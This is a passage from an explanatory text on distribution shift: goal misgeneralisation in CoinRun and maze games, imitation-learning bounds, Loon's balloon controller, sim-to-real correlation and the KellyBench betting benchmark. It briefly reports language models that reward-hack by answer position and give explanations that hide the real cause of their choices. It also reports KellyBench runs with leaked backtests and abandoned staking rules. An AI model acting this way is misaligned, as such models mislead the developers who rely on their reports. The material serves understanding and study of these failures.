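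The agent's network had a second output, which estimated future reward. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared these estimates across 950 images and found that they were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, although its estimate was highest just before the wall. So the network's reward predictions and its actions were both wrong, in different ways, and a developer who knew the predictions could still have been wrong about the behaviour.

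### Why more levels do not help

In training, every run that reaches the coin also reaches the end of the level. A reward for reaching the end would therefore have given each run the same score as the reward for the coin. If $J_{\text{coin}}$ and $J_{\text{end}}$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, then

$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi) = J_{\text{end}}(\pi) \quad\text{for every policy } \pi$$

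on the training levels. Averaging over more levels makes the estimate of this number more precise but doesn't separate the two goals. Testing on fresh levels doesn't help either, if the coin is at the right-hand end in those too.

A small amount of the right variation in training does help. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. Their chart shows that at 2%, the share of test runs in which the agent reached the end without the coin fell by roughly two-thirds. It fell further as the share of random coins rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in testing.

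A developer watching average reward would hardly notice the effect of these levels. Suppose 2% of training levels have a random coin, and an agent that runs right gets the coin in 55% of those levels and in all the others. Its average score is 0.991, compared with 1 for an agent that always seeks the coin. The learning algorithm can still use this difference, because it learns from individual episodes, including those where the agent missed the coin.

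*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and some substitute give different results on a share $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training stops at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may stop at this one. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is with a given algorithm.

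They measured this in three maze games. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in one corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse has to collect keys to open chests. With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until the two goals differed in about 10% of levels in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other tasks.

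### How far a shift can move expected reward

Let $p(s)$ be the share of time that an agent spends in state $s$ during training and $q(s)$ the share in deployment, and let the reward in each state lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. The change in average reward per step is $\sum_s (q(s)-p(s))\,r(s)$, which gives the bound

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\mathbb{E}_p[r]\right| \le (r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,D(p,q), \qquad D(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_s|p(s)-q(s)|.$$

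The distance $D$ is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no states in common. The average reward falls most when all of that probability moves from the states with the highest reward to those with the lowest. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the training average is 0.9 and $D$ is 0.2, the average in deployment is at least 0.7.

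The same bound applies to whole levels, with the success rate in place of the reward. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin is rarely at the right-hand end, so $D$ is close to 1 and the bound allows almost any success rate between 0 and 1. A coin-seeking agent would lose little from the change, while an agent that runs right would lose nearly half its score. How much an agent loses therefore depends on the policy it learned as well as on how much the levels changed.

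Small changes in the rules can add up over a run, as when a simulator gets friction or wind slightly wrong. Suppose that, from any given state and action, at most a share $\delta$ of the probability of the next state moves. One can then pair a training run with a deployment run so that they are still identical after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^t$. The two distributions of states at that point differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$, which is no more than $t\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected total over $T$ steps can therefore change by at most

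$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} t\,\delta = \frac{\delta\,T(T-1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the horizon. The growth is quadratic because an early difference can affect every later step.

### Errors that compound

An agent's own mistakes can have the same effect, even if its environment doesn't change. This is a common problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert. A car that learns to steer from a good driver mostly has examples from the middle of the lane. After one bad turn, it may be somewhere the driver never went, so it has no examples to copy.

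Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about this. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is now the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the expert's. In some problems, the extra cost really does grow with $T^2$.

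*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the agent is lost from then on, it loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. Suppose the agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps.

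| Length of run | Expected steps lost if each error costs one step | Expected steps lost if the agent never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

In situations the expert encounters, this agent is right 99.9% of the time, however long the run. If it cannot recover from an error, it is lost for an average of 37% of a 1,000-step run. Few runs are close to that average, because about 37% contain no error and the rest lose about 580 steps on average.

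The quadratic growth disappears if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose the expert could take over after any mistake and limit the extra cost to $u$. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra cost is then at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided the error rate $\varepsilon$ is measured in the situations the agent itself meets. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, the total cost of a 1,000-step run is at most 5 more than the expert's.

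To reduce errors in those situations, they propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy to copy it.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of these situations and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data, and repeat.

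DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, no method that asks the expert for advice can do better than simply copying the expert's demonstrations. For example, if a mistake sends the car over a cliff, the expert's advice can't help it recover.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on situations that its own actions lead to, so it is less exposed to this problem until the environment changes. During training in CoinRun, an agent that reached the right-hand end always got the coin, which ended the level. Training therefore never included an agent at the end wall with the coin behind it, and an agent that misses the coin once can stay there for the rest of the run.

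### Which goal an agent learns

The CoinRun agent may have learned to run right because that goal is simpler than reaching the coin. Koch and colleagues ran another test in which neither goal was simpler. They trained an agent to find a yellow gem placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, choosing by colour rather than shape, although going by either one would have earned the same reward in training.

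Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again on a second object. For some agents, they also included a distracting object that earned no reward. They then tested each of the 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

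The choices were surprisingly consistent. For the 108 agents that trained without distractors, Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the chance that an agent picks object A over object B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so the preferred feature depends on details of the training set-up. Agents also kept some preference for their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature.

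Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an agent by 10 numbers, compared with 4.8 million in the real network, and simulates how training would change those numbers. They fitted it only to agents with one training stage, and it predicted much of the behaviour of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

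This makes goal misgeneralisation look more predictable than the CoinRun result alone suggests, but predicting it requires a record of what the agent trained on and tests of similar agents, not only the agent's average reward. The evidence is also limited to one kind of network in simple mazes, with one seed per agent.

### Training against the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average with a worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the gap between its expected return and the best possible one:

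$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce that regret. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 levels out of 100, and a mouse always runs to the corner. The mouse's average score is 0.99, but the adversary can choose the remaining level every time, and the mouse's regret there is 1. Choosing levels by highest regret works better than choosing them by lowest score, because an adversary using scores could choose levels that nobody can solve.

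If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret in every level. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment. This guarantee holds only for an ideal adversary, because a real one has to find the levels that reveal the wrong goal and estimate the best possible score in each.

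The experiments compared two practical versions with ordinary training. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, both learned the right goal when 1% of levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When given the exact best possible score, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every non-zero share of such levels tested, down to 0.001%.

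However, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests when it had only an estimate of the best score. Regret is hard to estimate in that game's levels that reveal the wrong goal, because high scores there are hard to reach by chance. The adversary must also be able to produce such levels. ACCEL prevented the failure even when the original training set contained none, but only if its random changes could create them. The approach therefore suits a developer whose simulator can move the coin and who has a correct reward for the new position, even if the developer never thought of moving it.

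Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent see the new levels before the test, using a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The agent recorded the start of 50 levels without receiving any reward, and the method produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person looked at an image for each and picked the coin. After more practice with that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals collected it in 65.4%. The gain from a single human answer is useful, but it requires practice in the changed environment, which an agent with only one run may not get.

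### Language models

The same ambiguity can arise when developers train language models. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from labels that are always right. The model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code designed to fool the engineer. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when the training environment is ambiguous between goals. Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this result does not show how often it happens.

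*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) offers a closer parallel to CoinRun, using multiple-choice training questions whose correct answer is always A. The labels are correct, but the trained model chooses answers by their position. With four options, a model that always picked A would score 100% in training and 25% on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly across the positions. The change in behaviour also carried over to data outside the training set.

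Reading a model's explanation may not reveal the problem. The same paper describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers reordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always A. Models then gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects goal misgeneralisation with emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a language model behave badly in many unrelated ways. Unlike CoinRun, where the reward was correct, these experiments often train on bad behaviour, such as harmful advice, and the surprise is how widely it spreads. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that further training on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, which is closer to the CoinRun case.

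*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that deliberately bringing out an unwanted trait during training can suppress it at test time. Developers have to know which trait to bring out to use this remedy, whereas an adversary that searches for high regret can expose a wrong goal that nobody has identified.

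## Stratospheric balloons: from simulated flights to real ones

The CoinRun agent failed when something that had stayed constant in training changed. Engineers at Loon, a sister company of Google that used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access until 2021, knew in advance that real winds would differ from simulated ones. So they varied the winds in training, then compared the trained policy with the controller it was meant to replace in real flights. Marc Bellemare and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2020.

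### Steering with the wind

A Loon balloon cannot push itself sideways. It pumps in air to sink or vents air to rise, and so moves between layers where the wind blows in different directions. Its task, station-keeping, is to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, present a public simulator of the task and score a flight by the share of time it spends in range. Over $K$ steps, with the balloon $d_k$ km from the target at step $k$, this is

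$$\text{TWR50} = \frac{\text{number of steps with } d_k \le 50}{K}.$$

The controller has measurements of the wind at the balloon's own altitude but only forecasts for other altitudes. It also has to save power, because the pump runs on solar energy by day and on batteries at night. A balloon that uses too much power in the evening can hardly steer before dawn. A controller that chooses every three minutes whether to rise, sink or do nothing has $3^{960}$ possible plans for two days.

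*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as the full amount for each step in range, falling exponentially with distance outside it. A balloon far from the target therefore still gains by coming closer, which a score based only on time in range would not reflect. The reward also discourages heavy use of power.

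The researchers made the training winds by adding random noise to historical records (Osprey, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*). Similarly, in the public simulator, a neural network trained on past winds generates a forecast $W_0$ for every place, altitude and time. The simulator then adds a random disturbance $b$ to get the true wind, $W = W_0 + b$. The balloon drifts in $W$, but the agent sees only its own measurements and forecasts based on $W_0$. Every training flight therefore includes forecast errors, as every real flight does.

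The agent learned from tens of millions of simulated flight hours, using a form of the distributional method that Bellemare had helped develop in 2017. *Systems and Methods for Navigating Aerial Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by Candido, Gendron-Bellemare and Gong (2021), describes a system in which a policy counts as ready for operation once its reward score in simulation reaches a threshold.

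### Peru and the Pacific

Loon first tested a learned controller in July 2019, above Peru. A nearby balloon flew with StationSeeker, the older controller that engineers had tuned for years. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) reports that the balloon with the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. Candido, then Loon's chief technology officer, accepts that the result of one such contest could be luck.

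The larger test took place over the Pacific and lasted 39 days. A newer learned controller, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 flight hours in total. It kept balloons in range more often than StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, fly past it and turn back, while Perciatelli44 moved less and steered mainly to stay inside the 50 km circle. Greaves and Castro show the same difference in their simulator, where StationSeeker heads for the centre and gets blown out while Perciatelli44 stays near the edge.

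The simulated ranking therefore held in both tests, but it is harder to tell whether the size of the gain did. AI Business, a trade publication, cites averages from the *Nature* paper of 55.1% of the time in range for the learned controller and 40.5% for StationSeeker, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. Its article doesn't specify whether the flights were simulated or real. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives about 55%, for flights of several days or weeks, without separating simulated flights from real ones.

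The averages are probably from simulation. Loon ran the Pacific test where StationSeeker was already known for excellent results, and 40.5% seems too low for that. Candido gives no percentages for the Pacific flights, so his account confirms the ranking but not a gain of 14.6 percentage points. The gain there may well have been smaller, because the learned controller had less room to improve on StationSeeker than it would in average winds.

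Even 3,000 hours, or about 62 two-day flights, would give only a rough estimate of the gain. In the public simulator, Perciatelli44's results on single two-day flights have a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points, calculated from the margins of error that Pasetsky and colleagues report. If the real flights varied as much and were independent, the average over 62 of them would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If StationSeeker flew for as long, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point gain but too large to measure it well.

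The balloons flew in the same region during the same weeks, so they were not fully independent. Sharing winds made the comparison between the controllers fairer, but it also meant the test sampled fewer kinds of wind than 62 separate flights would have.

### The same controller in another simulator

Pasetsky and colleagues tested Perciatelli44 in the public simulator on 10,000 two-day flights, at random times between 2011 and 2014 and random places within 10 degrees of the equator. It kept the balloon in range 31.8% of the time. If the 55.1% comes from Loon's own simulations, the same controller scored 23 percentage points lower in a different simulator. Such a score depends on the mix of winds as well as the policy, so it poorly predicts time in range elsewhere.

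The ranking of controllers can change too. The researchers compared Perciatelli44 with a planner that uses a physical model of the balloon to plan its next 12 hours of actions and updates the plan every 72 minutes. With the same wind information, the planner stayed in range 39.4% of the time. It also scored higher on Perciatelli44's reward, 513 against 426, although it was optimising something slightly different. For these two controllers, at least, the reward was a reasonable substitute for time in range.

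When the researchers then increased the wind noise, the planner's lead over Perciatelli44 shrank. It disappeared at about three times the usual noise, and beyond that Perciatelli44 did better. The planner relies on its wind estimates however poor they are, whereas Perciatelli44 caps very high wind speeds before they enter its network, which may keep it from reacting erratically to winds it didn't encounter in training. A developer who tested only at the usual noise level would choose the planner, which might then do worse than Perciatelli44 in rougher winds.

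A third controller in the same paper has a more serious weakness. It also plans ahead with a model, using model predictive path integral control, but 92 of its 1,000 flights ended early because the pressure in the balloon got too high. Its average time in range was still close to Perciatelli44's, even though the researchers counted the rest of each such flight as time out of range. No flights ended early with the other two controllers, so an operator with one balloon would have good reason to prefer either of them.

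### Why a long flight can match the average

Apart from failures of that kind, a station-keeping balloon that drifts out of range loses reward while it is away, but the loss doesn't reduce what it can earn after it returns. In the coin-toss game, by contrast, a loss reduces every later bet, and the delivery robot never comes back from a fatal trip.

In a simple model, a balloon stays in range for 20 hours on average and then takes 16 hours on average to return, and its chance of leaving or returning doesn't depend on how long it has been in or out of range. Its long-run share of time in range is $20/36$, or 55.6%. How much individual flights vary around that average depends on their length.

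| Length of one flight | Average time in range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 55.6% | 27 points |
| 39 days | 55.6% | 7 points |
| 312 days | 55.6% | 2 points |

The table assumes that the starting state is drawn from the long-run mix. Loon's balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days, with a record of 312. In this model, an average over many simulated flights would predict a single flight lasting hundreds of days well, even though it would be a poor predictor of any two days.

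Real winds are less regular. According to Osprey, the mix of wind directions needed for station-keeping lasts only months at a time in the equatorial stratosphere, where the prevailing wind reverses about every 14 months. He adds that unusual disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during Loon's experiment, and that the controller might do worse elsewhere. A balloon in a poor season could stay out of range for weeks, and its average would reflect that season more than the long-run mix of winds. Thirty-nine days at one site is too limited a test to show how the controller performs over a year.

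Loon also wrapped the network in a safety layer designed to keep the balloon within safe limits. In the public simulator, a similar layer stops the pump when the battery falls below 2.5% of capacity and keeps it off until the charge recovers to 5%. Perciatelli44 triggered power-safety violations about 22 times per two-day flight, compared with 9 for the planner. Its score therefore reflects the network and the safety rules together, and the network alone might not do as well. Loon's engineers watched the Peru flights, but Candido reports that neither balloon needed human intervention.

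### Measuring how well a simulator predicts

Two controllers are enough to check a ranking but not to judge a simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) measures this with many comparisons, using what it calls the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. For $n$ policies with simulated scores $y_i$ and real scores $x_i$, it is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)^2}},$$

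where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that a better simulated score is no sign of a better real one. With only two policies, the correlation is always 1 if the ranking holds, however much the simulator exaggerates the gain.

Simulated and real scores can be highly correlated and still differ widely. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in simulation but 10%, 20% and 30% in reality, the correlation is exactly 1. A developer could use this simulator to choose the best policy, but would expect it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 30%, and would expect twice the real gain from switching to it from either of the others.

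Correlation can mislead in the other direction too. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, it is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, since small differences then decide the result. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, looks only at ranking mistakes and weights them by their cost. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes it as follows: for each policy, find all the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, take the largest real difference in score among them, and average these values. In symbols,

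$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|x_i-x_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i<y_j)\ne(x_i<x_j)\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real scores of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.48. If the simulator swaps the last two, the violation is $(0+0.02+0.02)/3$, or about 0.013, and choosing by simulation does little harm. If it swaps the first two, the violation is 0.20, and the developer picks a policy whose real score is 0.30 lower than the best one's.

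### Robot policies in 2026

Several recent benchmarks for robot arms report correlations between simulated and real results. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a programme of real-world robot tests. The correlation was 0.96 for scores and 0.98 for rankings. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

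*WorldComposer* (2026) tests four kinds of policy in generated scenes that resemble real ones. Across three tasks, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91 and were also close to equal, which a high correlation does not guarantee. But the comparison includes easier and harder versions of the tasks, and any policy is likely to do worse on the harder ones. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect differences in task difficulty, which are easier to reproduce in simulation than differences between two good policies.

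This concern is greater in *X2Real* (2026) because it compares one policy's results, those of Wall-oss-0.5, across different tasks. The researchers trained the policy on real demonstrations and matched the simulator's lighting, objects and robot to those in a real test booth.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Three tasks, at several levels of difficulty | 0.91 |
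| *X2Real* | General manipulation only | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | All tasks | 0.74 |

X2Real concludes that its simulator is adequate for evaluating real robots. That seems too strong for the full set of tasks, because the correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real success rates leaves about 45% of the variation in the real rates unexplained. The robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real attempts and 80% of simulated ones, but it used different methods in the two settings. If a policy succeeds for different reasons in simulation and in reality, a small change to the real setting could make it fail there without affecting its simulated score.

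*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that simulated results predicted real ones better when researchers ran the simulated tests under the constraints of real experiments. They used the same number of demonstrations in both and tested the last version of each policy, because picking the best of many versions would take too many trials on a real robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* suggests also adjusting the simulator's settings to raise the correlation between simulated and real results. Developers who do this should check the correlation on policies they didn't use for the adjustment.

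These studies compare one average with another. Even if an 80% success rate in simulation carries over perfectly, one in five real attempts fails. Such a forecast is less useful to someone who needs a robot to work once than to someone flying a balloon for months, because a single balloon flight includes many returns to range.

### Do complex systems defeat learning from past data?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that all these methods are limited. Computers run mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of it, whether by writing equations or by training a neural network. They think no one can obtain such a model of a complex system, whose parts interact and evolve, which is never in equilibrium, and which has no stable set of possible states. They count all organisms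 and all of inanimate nature as complex systems.

They base the argument on ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, what happens along one trajectory can depend on where it started and what has happened since. Machine learning fits a model $f$ by reducing its average error on past examples,

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example, with input $x_i$ and correct output $y_i$. This average is a good estimate of future error if future examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that when the process is non-ergodic, they don't, so excellent test results guarantee nothing. Because human intelligence is the product of a complex system and has to work among others, they conclude that machines will never have general intelligence.

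They accept that partial models of complex systems are useful for limited purposes, such as producing the mostly correct syntax of language models, and they concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove that machines lack an ability. They also reject the objection that a computer could simulate a brain from the laws of physics. They argue that nobody could measure the starting state of some $10^{26}$ interacting particles, and that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one trajectory.

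The weak step in Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the inference from non-ergodicity to a difference between training and deployment. In their example, the coin-toss game, the coin has the same odds before and after training, and an agent rewarded for log wealth can learn a profitable stake from past tosses. They anticipate this objection and say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity, such as rules that keep changing, must make real systems unlearnable. Distribution shift can also occur without non-ergodicity, as when someone moves the coin in the video game CoinRun.

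They are right that a shift removes the guarantee, but an agent may still do well without it, as a coin-seeking agent would after the coin moved. The stratosphere is part of inanimate nature and has the features they list, yet a controller that learned from past winds beat a carefully engineered one in winds that were new to it. The learned controller measured the wind around it as it flew, and training had given it responses that worked across a wide range of forecast errors, so it didn't need to predict the winds in detail. The simulator produced many plausible trajectories, so it didn't have to follow the true one either.

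Landgrebe and Smith could accept all this as a partial model serving a limited purpose. Station-keeping has one measurable goal and three basic actions, and the engineers knew that the main uncertainty would be the wind, for which they had years of records. The balloon flights don't test whether an agent can cope with changes that nobody thought to include in training, as general intelligence would have to. But they are evidence against a broader reading of the argument, that past data can't guide action in any complex system.

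Landgrebe and Smith propose testing machines on constantly renewed data that are held back from training, and they expect the machines to fail. Real balloon flights are such a test because the weather is new each day, and Loon's controller passed it near the equator. Landgrebe and Smith's warning would matter more to an operator who relied on the controller's Pacific results to use it at higher latitudes.

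## KellyBench: language models betting through a changing football season

A bettor who loses money has less to bet afterwards, unlike a balloon that drifts out of range. KellyBench, published in April 2026 by Grady and colleagues at the London start-up General Reasoning, had language models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, while both the bankroll and the league kept changing.

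Grady and colleagues did not train the models on betting, so there is no average training reward to compare with the results. The relevant average is instead the backtest, which is the profit a betting strategy would have made on past matches. The models calculated it themselves before and during the season.

### How a run works

Each run covers one season of 120 matchdays. The model starts with £220, which Grady and colleagues scale up to £100,000 when they report results. On every matchday:

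1. The model sees the day's matches and a bookmaker's odds from shortly before kick-off.
2. It writes and runs programs that forecast the results and suggest bets. It has match records going back to 1993 and player statistics going back to 2008, but no internet access.
3. It bets on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It must place at least one bet, but a penny is enough.
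4. The environment settles the bets and gives the model the latest results and player statistics.

A model makes between 500 and 1,000 tool calls (actions such as running a program or placing a bet) over a season. Its reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, the same log reward that improved the typical run in the coin-toss game. This reward suits someone who cares about growth in a single run, but KellyBench does not give the models the true odds.

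The season opened with Burnley, a newly promoted team, at home to the champions, Manchester City. The odds on Burnley were 8.0, so a winning £1 bet would have returned £8, including the stake. Dividing 1 by the odds gives an implied chance of 12.5% for Burnley, 18.2% for a draw and 75.2% for City. These add up to 105.9%, and the extra 5.9% is the bookmaker's margin on that match.

In one run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the forecasting program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating City. The model staked £28, or 12.7% of its bankroll, on a Burnley win, a draw and fewer than 2.5 goals. City won 3–0, and all three bets lost.

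### Results over 25 runs

Five models each played the season five times.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

Every model lost money on average. Three runs made a profit, each from a different model, and the six runs that went bankrupt came from three models. Gemini had one of the best runs, but its median run lost everything.

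The mean return doesn't show how many runs went bankrupt. GLM-5's mean return of −51.6% could describe a model that reliably loses half its money, but one of its five runs lost everything. The average log reward gives bankruptcy too much weight. A run that ends with nothing has a total log reward of $\ln 0$, or minus infinity, which makes the average for the whole group minus infinity too. GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi therefore tie for last place by that measure. A run that ends with a single penny scores about −10, although a penny is hardly better than nothing. Reporting the median and the share of bankrupt runs separately avoids both problems.

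The two averages are closer for Opus, which never went bankrupt. Its average log reward corresponds to a loss of about 14%, and its mean loss was 11.2%.

A bettor who always stakes the same share of what is left never reaches zero. In several of the bankrupt runs, the model had abandoned any such rule. In one run, Gemini kept betting £10 however little it had left. In one Kimi run, a garbled command staked 98% of the bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton, and in another, Kimi bet everything on its last match. Grady and colleagues found that in 7 of the 25 runs, the model wrote code for Kelly stakes and then didn't use it.

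Five runs per model give only a rough average. The first version of the benchmark had three, and the mean returns were −11% for Opus, −13.6% for GPT-5.4 and −43.3% for Gemini, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*. After two more runs each, GPT-5.4's mean was higher than Opus's, and Gemini's had fallen by almost 23 percentage points.

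### Why backtests promised profits

Most models tested strategies on past seasons before they started betting, and often found one that would have made money. They then did worse with it in the actual season.

In 7 of the 25 runs, information about match results leaked into the backtest or the forecasts. In one Opus run, the backtest showed a return of 9,858% because the model had adjusted its probabilities using the same matches it then tested them on. That run still did best of the Opus runs over the season, gaining 21.5%, because the model kept its stakes small, which limited the harm the misleading backtest could do.

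A backtest without bugs can still overstate a strategy's profit if the model tries many strategies and keeps the best. Suppose 20 strategies would each lose 5% on average, and luck shifts each backtested return with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their luck is independent, the best of the 20 will show a profit of about 14% on average. The remedy is to test the chosen strategy on matches that weren't used to choose it. One GLM-5 run found a strategy with a backtested profit of 2.62% and used it to bet without doing this test.

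Grady and colleagues also gave a person with two years' experience building football models a week to work on the task. They designed about 260 features, such as measures of a team's recent form, and kept fewer than 10. Even if all 260 had been useless, about 13 would have passed a 5% significance test by chance. Several features worked for a few seasons and then failed in the final backtest.

The models could have learned more from comparing their forecasts with the odds than from backtested profits, because any profit depended on forecasting better than the bookmaker. In one run, GPT-5.4 made around 160 tool calls before its first bet and found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmaker's. Their log loss, the average of $-\ln p$ where $p$ is the probability given to the actual outcome, was 0.974, compared with 0.971 for the odds. The model concluded that it had no advantage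 and sensibly bet a penny on 60% of matchdays.

### Betting with misjudged odds

Grady and colleagues give a formula for how fast a bettor's wealth grows when their probabilities are wrong. Let $p^*(x)$ be the true probability of result $x$, $q(x)$ the market's estimate and $p(x)$ the bettor's own. At fair odds, a winning bet of £1 on $x$ returns $1/q(x)$. The bettor divides the whole bankroll among the results in proportion to $p$, which is the Kelly stake if $p$ is right. When $x$ happens, this multiplies wealth by $p(x)/q(x)$, so the growth rate per bet is

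$$g = \sum_x p^*(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = D(p^*\,\|\,q) - D(p^*\,\|\,p), \qquad D(a\,\|\,b)=\sum_x a(x)\ln\frac{a(x)}{b(x)}.$$

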